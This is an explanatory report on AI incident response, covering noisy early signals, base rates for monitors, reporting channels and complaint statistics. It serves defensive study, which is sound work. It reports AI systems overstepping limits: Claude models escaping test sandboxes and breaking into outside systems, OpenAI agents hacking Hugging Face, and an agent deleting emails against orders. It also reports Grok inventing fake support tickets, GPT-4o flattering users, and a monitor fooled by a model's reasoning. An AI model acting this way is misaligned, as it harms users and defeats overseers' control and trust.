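# Fast noisy signals and slow reliable evidence in AI incident response

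## What arrives first, what arrives later, and why early signals mislead

AI incident response is the work of containing and repairing the harm an AI system does, after someone notices a problem. Most of these systems are large language models, which hold conversations, write code and increasingly act on their own on computers and the web. When a model misbehaves after release, the company running it usually hears within hours, through alerts from monitoring software, user complaints and screenshots on social media. A careful account of what happened and why takes weeks or months. Someone has to decide whether to act before that account is ready, and most of the alerts they have at that point will turn out to be false alarms.

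People often use "incident response" interchangeably with "incident reporting" and "information sharing". The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, distinguishes the three. Incident response happens in real time, under pressure, and the developer's own technical, legal and security teams lead it. Incident reporting is formal notice to a public authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of findings among developers, researchers and governments, and no particular event has to trigger it. The Forum thinks voluntary sharing generally suits near misses and doubtful signals better than formal reporting does, because broad reporting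 duties would make serious cases hard to pick out. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, since they would have to file the reports, but the concern about volume is valid. The Forum also rightly notes that having a channel for receiving reports does not mean anyone is able to act on them.

### Signals, incidents and errors

A signal is unconfirmed information suggesting that a model may be misbehaving. The term comes from drug safety, where it has a legal definition. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) defines a signal as information that points to a new, possibly causal link between a treatment and an event, where the link is likely enough "to justify verificatory action". The guideline cautiously defines a "refuted signal" as one for which assessors, after investigating, cannot establish a causal link "at that point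 in time".

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. Wei and Heim (2025) use the word in this wide sense in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, and note that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts an event as an incident only if it caused actual harm, and calls an event that could plausibly have led to harm a "hazard". The wide sense suits responders, who have to deal with a near miss before they know whether it will cause harm.

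A false alarm is a signal that points to a problem that does not exist. A miss is a real problem that raised no signal, or whose signal somebody dismissed. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a set of test cases for language models that watch other models for misbehavior, turns these into rates:

- The miss rate is the number of real problems the monitor overlooked, divided by all real problems. Sensitivity is the rest: the share of real problems that the monitor catches.
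- The false alarm rate is the number of harmless cases the monitor flagged, divided by all harmless cases.

A responder can judge how far to trust an alert by its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be real problems. This depends on the base rate, meaning how common the problem is before anyone considers a signal, as well as on the monitor's error rates. If the problem is rare enough, a monitor with a tiny false alarm rate can still produce almost nothing but false alarms.

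### The order of arrival

The delays below are typical ones, and real cases depart from them.

| Source | Usual delay | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated monitor | Seconds to minutes | That one conversation or action fits a pattern somebody chose to look for | Whether the match is a real problem; anything nobody thought to look for |
| User flags and social media | Hours to days | That people are unhappy, including about things no test covers | How common the problem is; whether the model changed or only the attention paid to it |
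| Press and outside researchers | Days | Concrete examples, and harm to people who are not users | How typical the examples are; what went wrong inside the company |
| Repeated internal tests | Days to weeks | Whether the behavior recurs under controlled conditions, how often, and in which versions | Behavior outside the range of the tests |
| Root cause | Weeks | Which change produced the problem, and so which fix should last | How much harm users suffered; sometimes no single cause exists |
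| Independent investigation | Months | Whether the company's own account holds up | Anything beyond the access the company granted; it also comes too late to limit the harm |

Some signals arrive so early that a monitor can act on them before any person knows of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes software that detects when one of the company's Claude models tries to break out of a testing environment. The software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This safeguard is for tests, where the forbidden behavior is fairly easy to specify, but problems in released products are vaguer.

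OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI published its fuller account on May 2 and still described its explanation of the cause as an early assessment.

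The fast signals were right in this case, and the more formal evidence had been wrong. Before launch, OpenAI's internal tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway. None of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, and slow evidence should be trusted only about what it measures.

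According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a bug began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers on August 5, 2025, which made the answers worse. Users complained early in the month, but Anthropic could hardly distinguish their complaints from normal feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when reports had become more frequent and persistent. Two more bugs appeared on August 25 and 26. In the worst hour, on August 31, the first bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests while other users saw nothing wrong, so the reports contradicted one another. Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. On September 12, more than five weeks after the first bug began, Anthropic announced in its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes.

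Sometimes the victim responds to an incident before the developer knows that its own models caused it. During testing in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI took a week or more to work out that the attack came from its own models, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. Independent investigators reported later still. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covered events from June 26 to July 13. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published on August 26, about six weeks after the last of those events.

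### The base-rate problem

Early alerts mislead mostly because harmful conversations are rare, so even a monitor with a low error rate can raise far more false alerts than real ones. Suppose a service carries 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it would raise 90 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones.

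It catches 90 harmful conversations and misses 10. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which comes to about 10,000. The day's total is some 10,090 alerts, of which 90 are real, or 0.9%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{P(\text{alert}\mid\text{harmful})\,P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{alert}\mid\text{harmful})\,P(\text{harmful})+P(\text{alert}\mid\text{harmless})\,P(\text{harmless})}$$

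The left side is the probability that a conversation is harmful given that the monitor flagged it, which is the positive predictive value. With the numbers filled in:

$$\frac{0.9\times0.00001}{0.9\times0.00001+0.001\times0.99999}\approx0.009$$

Improving the monitor's sensitivity barely helps, because even if it caught all 100 harmful conversations, only 1% of its alerts would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold would raise that share to about 8%. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about nine in every million harmless conversations. The number of alerts is also a poor guide to how many conversations are harmful. If harmful conversations doubled to 200, total alerts would rise from 10,090 to 10,180, which is less than 1% and about as much as the total varies by chance from day to day. Reading all the alerts at three minutes each would take more than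 60 people a full working day.

The alert is still useful. It multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by 900 (0.9 divided by 0.001), but those odds started near one in 100,000. A second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, would multiply them by 900 again and raise the probability to about 89%. This is the case for waiting for slower evidence, and also for screening alerts in two stages, but both depend on the second piece of evidence being independent. When Anthropic checked whether monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught its 2026 testing incidents, it found that they would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the break-in as part of a simulation. A second monitor reading the same reasoning might well have made the same mistake.

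In those incidents, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests before release, and Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more cases. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and no others as severe. The first pass looked only for signs of internet access, so most of its flags were not meant to indicate misbehavior, and the result should not be read as a positive predictive value. It still left a very large number of transcripts to review. One of the four incidents dated from January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because an earlier search had missed the batch of transcripts that contained it.

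*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models predict unethical actions before they happen, assumes that 8% of cases are bad. It counts a monitor as informative if at least 70% of its flags are right and it misses no more than a quarter of the bad cases. No model in the evaluation met both criteria. The 8% base rate is 8,000 times the one in the invented service, so the real task may be much harder. Incidents are also rare in news coverage. The OECD monitor sorts through about 1,000 AI-related news events a day to find around 10 incidents or hazards, though the same page also gives a figure of 30 a day.

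### Drug safety and computer security

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines by regulators and manufacturers after they go on sale, met this problem early because trials are small. A trial of 3,000 people will miss a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 about three times out of four. Such rare harms come to light only once very many people take the drug, and regulators then depend heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send in voluntarily. But a patient who falls ill after taking a tablet may have fallen ill anyway. *What is a signal?*, from UMC, the centre in Uppsala that screens the World Health Organization's global database of such reports, calls a signal "essentially only a hypothesis", and it typically takes more than one report to make one. A national regulator may change the patient leaflet, issue a warning or withdraw the drug only after further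 assessment. Attention also distorts the reports. The European Medicines Agency uses the term "stimulated reporting" for reports that follow a press article or a lawsuit, and a viral screenshot of a chatbot can presumably affect user flags in the same way. Statistical tests help to distinguish a real rise in reports from chance, within limits.

In security alert handling, analysts read software warnings about possible break-ins to a company's computers. The software checks enormous numbers of log-ins, file transfers and network connections, nearly all of them innocent, much as in the invented example. Analysts cannot read every warning with equal care, so they have learned to put some aside. This habit can lead people to miss real problems, which has begun to happen at AI developers. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had in some cases dismissed automated flags on training environments,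 the practice tasks on which it trains models, as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic does not attribute these dismissals to a long run of false alarms, though such a run would teach people to dismiss flags.

The comparison with medicines is weak in places that matter to a responder. A tablet sold today is normally the same as one sold ten years ago, so reports from different years can be combined. AI products can change from week to week, and users may be on a new version before there are enough complaints to judge the old one. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding tool in spring 2026 to three separate changes, shipped on March 4, March 26 and April 16. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, and together they looked like one broad, patchy decline.

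A model is also much easier to withdraw than a drug. Withdrawing a drug means reaching pharmacies, doctors and patients who have it at home, whereas OpenAI put ChatGPT back on the older version of GPT-4o in about a day. Being too cautious early on is therefore a less serious mistake with a model than with a medicine, and easier to undo.

Developers can also store a model's conversations as text and search them months later, whereas a doctor who suspects a drug has to reconstruct what the patient took and when. This advantage is smaller for released products than for internal tests. During the 2025 bugs, Anthropic's privacy rules limited when engineers could open users' conversations, particularly those that nobody had sent in as feedback. This kept them from seeing examples they needed to reproduce the bugs.

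Computer security is closer to AI in its speed and its logs, but its analysts look for something different. They try to establish whether someone broke in without permission, which either happened or did not. An AI analyst may have to judge how much a model flatters its users, which is a matter of degree, or explain a complaint that the model has "got worse". That complaint may come from a change in training, a line in a system prompt or a request that went to the wrong server, none of which requires an intruder.

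## Choosing which sources of early warning to collect

A company with a model in use can learn of trouble from the feedback buttons in its own product, its support desk, social media, outsiders who write in, researchers, and public databases of AI incidents. Nobody has time to read all of these properly, so a responder needs to know how early each source's reports come, how much they leave out, and how often they are right. Drug safety researchers have measured these for medicines. The evidence for AI is thinner, and some of it comes from single cases.

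### Feedback buttons, support tickets and forums

A thumbs-down arrives within moments of the answer it rates, with the conversation attached. This is valuable because it gives staff permission to read the conversation, and Anthropic's engineers often lacked that permission during the 2025 bugs.

But a feedback button records what users dislike, so it can miss faults that they enjoy. OpenAI reported that training for the flattering GPT-4o update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such ratings can favor more agreeable answers. There was little reason to expect the button to catch the flattery, since it may well have helped cause it. Even when users do dislike a change, their complaints can get lost among ordinary grumbling, as happened with Claude.

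Support tickets come later and in smaller numbers than thumbs-down ratings, but they tend to explain what happened. They usually come from people who have lost something, such as a file, money or access to an account. Developers publish very little about how well their support desks work as a warning system, but a company can check whether complaints reach a person at all. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a Centre for Long-Term Resilience study of misbehaving models, lists a case in which xAI's chatbot Grok told a user for months that human teams were reviewing the user's suggested edits to Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia. Grok supplied ticket numbers and promised answers within 48 to 72 hours, but the tickets and the review did not exist. A user who complains to the model and gets a reply like that has no reason to complain anywhere else.

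User forums can provide very early warnings. In late November 2022, someone complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called "Sidney" was rude and insulting. About eleven weeks later, on February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot, whose internal name was Sydney, to its first public users. The scandal came on February 16, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which the bot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft capped the length of conversations the next day. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to the forum complaint only after the scandal.

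Microsoft may have ignored an early warning, but the complaint may have been about a different model from the one that launched. Microsoft said that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature built on earlier models, which it had been testing in India since late 2020. The complaint was also a post on a general help forum, where the people preparing the launch may never have looked. A fairly modest lesson for responders is that somebody who knows the product should read the forum, including the part that serves small test markets.

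### How much goes unreported

Channels that depend on people choosing to complain miss most of what happens. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Even in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85% went unreported. *Web-Based Signal Detection Using Medical Forums Data in France* adds that access to filed reports can be slow.

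Multiplying the number of reports to correct for under-reporting could give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of nine. If 6% of cases get reported, each report represents about 17 cases, but it represents between five and six if 18% get reported and 50 if only 2% do. Worse, stimulated reporting can change the share of cases that get reported. If that share rises from 2% to 4%, reports double while the problem stays the same size.

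Hazell and Shakir measured how many adverse drug reactions go unreported. Explanations for this underreporting usually start with a list by the British drug safety physician William Inman, which includes doctors' belief that only safe drugs reach the market, fear of looking foolish for reporting a suspicion, fear of being sued, ignorance of what to report, and lethargy. Most of these reasons apply fairly well to reporting problems with chatbots. Users may assume that the company has already noticed the problem, or that they wrote a bad prompt. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that professional developers may be unable to share transcripts because of confidentiality, and that less technical users may not realize that odd behavior is worth reporting.

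Lethargy should matter less for AI, because pressing a button under an answer is far easier than filling in a medical form. But a patient with a rash knows about it, while a user whose coding agent falsely reports that it has saved a file may not find out for weeks, if ever. A user whom the model has flattered into a bad decision may even be grateful. There is no good reason to think that 94% is the right figure for AI, and it could easily be higher for the behavior that developers worry about most.

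### Social media

People post on social media about things they would never report, but when the WEB-RADR project tested social media as a source of warnings about medicines, the result was discouraging. *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) describes the test, which used Twitter and Facebook posts about 75 drugs from March 2012 to March 2015. The researchers gathered 4.3 million posts to test against 200 validated safety signals, and 2.0 million to test against 62 changes that the US Food and Drug Administration had made to drug labels. They used software to pick out mentions of drugs and reactions, then applied simple counts and standard disproportionality formulas, which flag a reaction that makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. They ran the same methods on VigiBase, the World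 Health Organization's database of reports, for the same three years.

Each method's score was the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen real harm above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| | Social media | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, 200 validated signals | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
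| Accuracy score, 62 label changes | 0.48 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.67 |
| Validated signals detected early, at best | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| Label changes detected early, at best | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

Social media did no better than a coin flip at telling real harms from false ones, so the few harms it detected before the dates given in the reference list are hard to credit to the method. Caster and colleagues concluded that broad statistical screening of Twitter and Facebook performs poorly and that nobody should do it at the expense of other safety work. VigiBase did not do well either, since it missed at least two thirds of the harms on each list until after those dates.

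*The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 studies, disputes this verdict. It argues that WEB-RADR's conclusion is severely weakened by its method of finding reactions, which was mainly to match strings of text and was very basic even for its time. The objection has some force, because software that cannot recognize a side effect described in ordinary speech will fail however informative the posts are. *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box Warnings, Labeling Changes, or Withdrawals* reviewed 14 studies, most of which found signals three months to nine years before regulators acted. Most of the successes came from specialized health forums, where people describe their own treatment and stay more or less on topic.

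But these studies took harms that regulators had already confirmed and looked back for earlier traces of them. Such a search will often find something, but it doesn't show how many equally convincing traces were false alarms. Forum complaints also differ from the reports regulators receive. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared posts on AskaPatient with reports to the US regulator. For pain in people taking the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, 2.5% of the forum complaints were serious, compared with 38.2% of the official reports, and the people posting were on average ten years younger.

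For AI, the most thorough attempt is by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. They looked for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer does not share, and for milder related behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting deception or shock, and contained an image or a link to a shared conversation. They used a cheap language model to remove obviously irrelevant posts, instructing it to keep any doubtful ones. They then used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the screenshots and score each post from 0 to 9, instructing it to assume an ordinary error in doubtful cases. They counted posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event.

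| Stage (October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026) | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

In one of the incidents, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its owner repeatedly told it to stop. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In the one that scored 8, the maintainers of a popular programming library rejected an agent's code, and the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming the person responsible.

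The total depends heavily on the minimum score for counting an incident. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which the researchers use for clear evidence that is partial, minor or somewhat doubtful. Raising the minimum to 6 would reduce the total to 182, and raising it to 7 would reduce it to 30. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases and includes only those in which an agent clearly and deliberately acted against its user's intention.

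To check the scoring, two experts and nine models each rated 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The two experts scored 0.70 against each other, and Claude scored 0.77 against the experts' average. Claude's score is respectable and suggests that language models have largely overcome the text-matching problem that hampered WEB-RADR. The comparison somewhat favors Claude, because an average of two people's ratings is steadier, and so easier to agree with, than either person's alone. The researchers also chose the 52 posts to include many clear examples. The test cannot show what share of the 895 would prove real if someone contacted the users and asked for the logs.

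Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. A general rise in complaints about AI therefore does not explain the increase, but wider use of agents might. The researchers say they cannot separate a growing tendency to misbehave from wider use of agents or better reporting, because they do not know how many conversations went well.

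Later counts from the same project are easy to misread. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported more than 300 cases for July 2026, almost twice June's total. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported over 1,600 for the year so far. But the project had counted 319 in the 32 days to March 12. Unless its method has changed, July had about as many cases as late winter, and much of the doubling came from a low count in June.

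A responder should treat posts on X as a source of examples. They are better for this than posts about medicines, because a post about a chatbot can include the conversation itself, while a post about a medicine comes without the patient's medical record. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider links to conversations on the chatbot's own site impossible to doctor, but screenshots are easy to fake. The search also finds only posts that match its terms, so it would probably have missed a model that had become sycophantic or worse at its job. X also overrepresents people who work with technology, so a hospital clerk with a misbehaving chatbot is unlikely to post about it there.

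The main argument for this method is speed, which is still mostly undemonstrated. The researchers think such monitoring could pick up an incident within minutes, and they mention an earlier failure of the coding agent Replit that became public on X first and forced a change to the product. Their study shows that posts about incidents exist and that software can find them, but not whether developers would hear of problems sooner from X than from their own logs. WEB-RADR studied the equivalent question for medicines, but nobody has yet done so for AI on that scale.

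### Outside tips and researchers' disclosures

Internal monitoring can fail without anyone noticing, and an outsider may then be the only source of warning left. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a failure, drawn from the company's Risk Report of August 14, 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate the answers. The failure did not involve the public product. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic.

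An absence of alerts from those platforms would have looked the same as good behavior. When Anthropic eventually had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message the contractors had sent, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from people whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that other, unknown gaps like this exist. An easy precaution is to send a harmless test message through each monitored route at regular intervals and check that the alert arrives.

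In April 2026 Anthropic received an outside tip about the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. The tip alerted Anthropic to a problem that its internal monitoring had missed for weeks, and the company contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it. One case doesn't show how accurate tips are in general, and a company may receive a great many worthless tips for every good one.

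Researchers' disclosures are usually the most accurate reports a company gets, because they come with a method for repeating the result. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it output text from its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI on August 30, 2023, and waited the 90 days customary in security research before publishing on November 28. A company loses that lead time if it has no address for such reports or nobody reads them. But disclosures are very incomplete, because researchers study what interests them.

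False reports can also overwhelm a channel that is open to anyone. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. The scheme worked well for years and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Then people started sending in long, plausible reports, written by language models, of flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the share of reports that proved real had fallen from over 15% to under 5%, which meant the maintainers were reading more than 20 reports for each real flaw. They stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

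Rejecting every AI-written report would be a mistake. In autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find dozens of genuine bugs in curl, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was delighted with them. People also sent in guesses, because there was a reward for finding bugs and AI made reports easy to write. Ending the payments removes the motive for sending junk, but also some of the motive for careful work. If maintainers ask for a demonstration they can run themselves, people who are guessing will find that a nuisance, while serious reporters would produce one anyway.

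### Public incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents are usually too slow for a responder. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that a report can take days, weeks or even months to appear in one, and that the databases rely on the press, which prefers stories with a victim. The AI Incident Database, the best known of them, held only a small fraction of the incidents that Shaffer Shane's team had found on X. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 109 new entries in that database from February to April 2026. These cover every sort of AI harm, and some concern older events.

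Databases also reuse one another's material. The OECD's monitor logged a news story about the July counts from X as a separate incident. The entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), includes AI-generated text stating that the article describes direct and significant harms. Adding up totals from several databases may therefore count the same post more than once.

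They are more useful for learning what kinds of failure to look for, though this depends on how well the entries are classified. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) reports a test of this method. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified 10 incidents in five ways, including the severity of the harm and the risk level under the EU's AI Act, and then settled their differences. Eight models did the same task. On three of the five classifications, several models agreed with the settled answers at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance.

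The team then rewrote the instructions for the EU levels, after which Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human benchmark on all five. But they developed and tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents, and with so few, one changed answer moves a simple agreement score by ten percentage points. The team calls the work a pilot and plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing. The more useful result for a responder is that the two human reviewers agreed only weakly on severity, with a weighted kappa of 0.31. That is a low standard for a model to match, and it suggests that a severity label in a database deserves about as much trust as one person's opinion.

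### What a report form should ask for

A team that can staff only two channels should probably choose flags with the conversation attached and an inbox that outsiders can find. The next channel to add is a narrow search of social media for the product's name. The team can leave databases until the emergency is over.

Whatever the channel, a good form saves the investigator days. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, set out what a government reporting system has to settle: which events count, what information to give and how, who reports, by when, who sees the reports, and what penalties or protections apply. They warn that broad or vague requirements can discourage people from reporting or swamp the system with poor reports, and they would make reporting compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events. A company designing a form for its own users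 faces the same choice on a smaller scale. The scoring rules that Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave their model are a good guide to the details, because they spell out what separates a credible post from a weak one. A form along those lines would ask for:

- the conversation itself, as a link or a complete log, with a screenshot only if there is nothing better, and permission for staff to open it;
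- what the user had asked for, including any standing instructions or earlier prohibitions, since otherwise nobody can tell disobedience from a misunderstanding;
- what the model did, separately from what the user thinks it was trying to do;
- the product, the model version if the user can see it, and the time with its time zone;
- what the user lost, whether they can get it back, and whether the model is still running;
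- whether it happened again on a second attempt;
- whether this was ordinary use or a test, and whether the user saw it happen or read about it;
- a way to reach the user with questions.

The form should not ask users to rate severity. If two trained reviewers with the same instructions agree so poorly, thousands of untrained users with no instructions will do worse. The question about losses gives staff a firmer basis for judging severity. The software can fill in the version and time automatically. Of the remaining fields, only the conversation and one sentence about what went wrong should be required, because each additional required field will deter some of the few people willing to report.

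## Telling a real rise in complaints from normal variation

Suppose a company releases a new version of its chatbot and 60 users complain that it flatters them. Whether 60 is a lot depends on how many other complaints came in and how often users complained of flattery before. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects and use disproportionality formulas to deal with it.

### Comparing shares of complaints

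Take these invented figures:

| | Flattery | Everything else | All complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Older versions | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Flattery makes up 6% of complaints about the new version and 2% of complaints about the older ones. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{60/1{,}000}{200/10{,}000}=\frac{0.06}{0.02}=3.0$$

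The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds, meaning flattery complaints divided by all the others:

$$\text{ROR}=\frac{60/940}{200/9{,}800}=\frac{60\times9{,}800}{940\times200}\approx3.1$$

The two ratios are close when the complaint is a small share of the total. If flattery made up 60% of complaints in one group and 20% in the other, the PRR would still be 3 but the ROR would be 6.

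A ratio of 3 could still be luck. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* gives the usual way to put a 95% confidence interval around a PRR, which starts from the standard error of its logarithm:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{60}-\tfrac{1}{1{,}000}+\tfrac{1}{200}-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}}\approx0.143$$

The interval runs from 2.3 to 4.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far a table departs from what we would expect if the version made no difference, is about 63, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the usual 5% level.

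The standard thresholds come from *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001), which required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. The flattery complaints easily meet all three. Analysts still use these thresholds, though *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* also corrects for testing many pairs of drug and reaction at once.

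Evans and colleagues tried their thresholds on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in Britain, and got 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known side effects, and 13% probably came from the disease being treated. The other 17%, about 80 signals, needed further work. A chatbot company should likewise expect most of its signals to repeat known faults, so it needs a list of those to check against. It should also expect some signals to reflect who uses the product. For example, an app popular with lonely people will attract complaints about loneliness whichever model runs it.

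The method can be fast. *Early signal detection of adverse events following influenza vaccination* applied it to past reports from the Australian state of Victoria, where alerts had been issued for two real problems with flu vaccines: fever and allergic reactions. The ratios would have crossed the thresholds 15 and 11 days before those alerts. The only other crossing came in the first two weeks of the 2011 season, when there were presumably few reports.

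Small numbers cause many false signals. If a company sorts complaints into 400 narrow categories and expects 0.05 complaints a week in each, about 20 categories will receive at least one complaint in a given week by chance alone. Each of those will show at least 20 times the expected number. Requiring at least three complaints in a category before flagging it removes most of these false signals. A more gradual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the ratio of observed to expected reports towards "no effect" when there are few reports. *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation* introduced a version of this in 1998 for the World Health Organization's database. *Challenges and Opportunities of Real-World Data* explains that the method starts by assuming the drug and the reaction are unrelated, and that it takes a fair number of reports to overcome that assumption.

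A simple formula, used in *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib*, adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count before dividing:

| Observed | Expected | Plain ratio | Shrunk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 23.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The bottom row is the flattery example. Flattery makes up 260 of all 11,000 complaints, so the expected count among the new version's 1,000 is 23.6. The ratio is 2.5 rather than 3.0 because this comparison group includes the new version itself. Shrinkage reduces the ratio for the single complaint from 20 to 2.7 and barely changes the ratio for the 60 flattery complaints. The single complaint still ranks slightly higher, so the ibrutinib study also required an expected count above 3 and a confidence interval that excluded "no effect".

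Bate and colleagues ran their method on one quarterly update of the database, which typically added about 35,000 reports. It picked out 1,004 pairs of drug and reaction. Of these, 307 were potentially serious, and 53 of those involved new drugs. Only 12 of the 53 were missing from the reference works the team checked, few enough for an expert panel to read carefully. Shrinkage also delays the detection of real but rare problems, so a single credible report of something grave deserves attention whatever its ratio.

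### Why the ratio is not a rate of harm

The PRR is calculated only from complaints and doesn't account for how many conversations went well, so a PRR of 3 does not mean that the new version flatters people three times as often. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) lists this limitation among the weaknesses of voluntary vaccine reports, along with under-reporting and the lack of a fair comparison group.

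Suppose the older versions' 10,000 complaints came from 50 million conversations and the new version's 1,000 came from 20 million. Flattery complaints would then have fallen from 4 per million conversations to 3. The PRR would still be 3.0, because other complaints fell much further, from 196 per million to 47. An update that fixes other common problems but leaves flattery unchanged can therefore make flattery appear to have increased.

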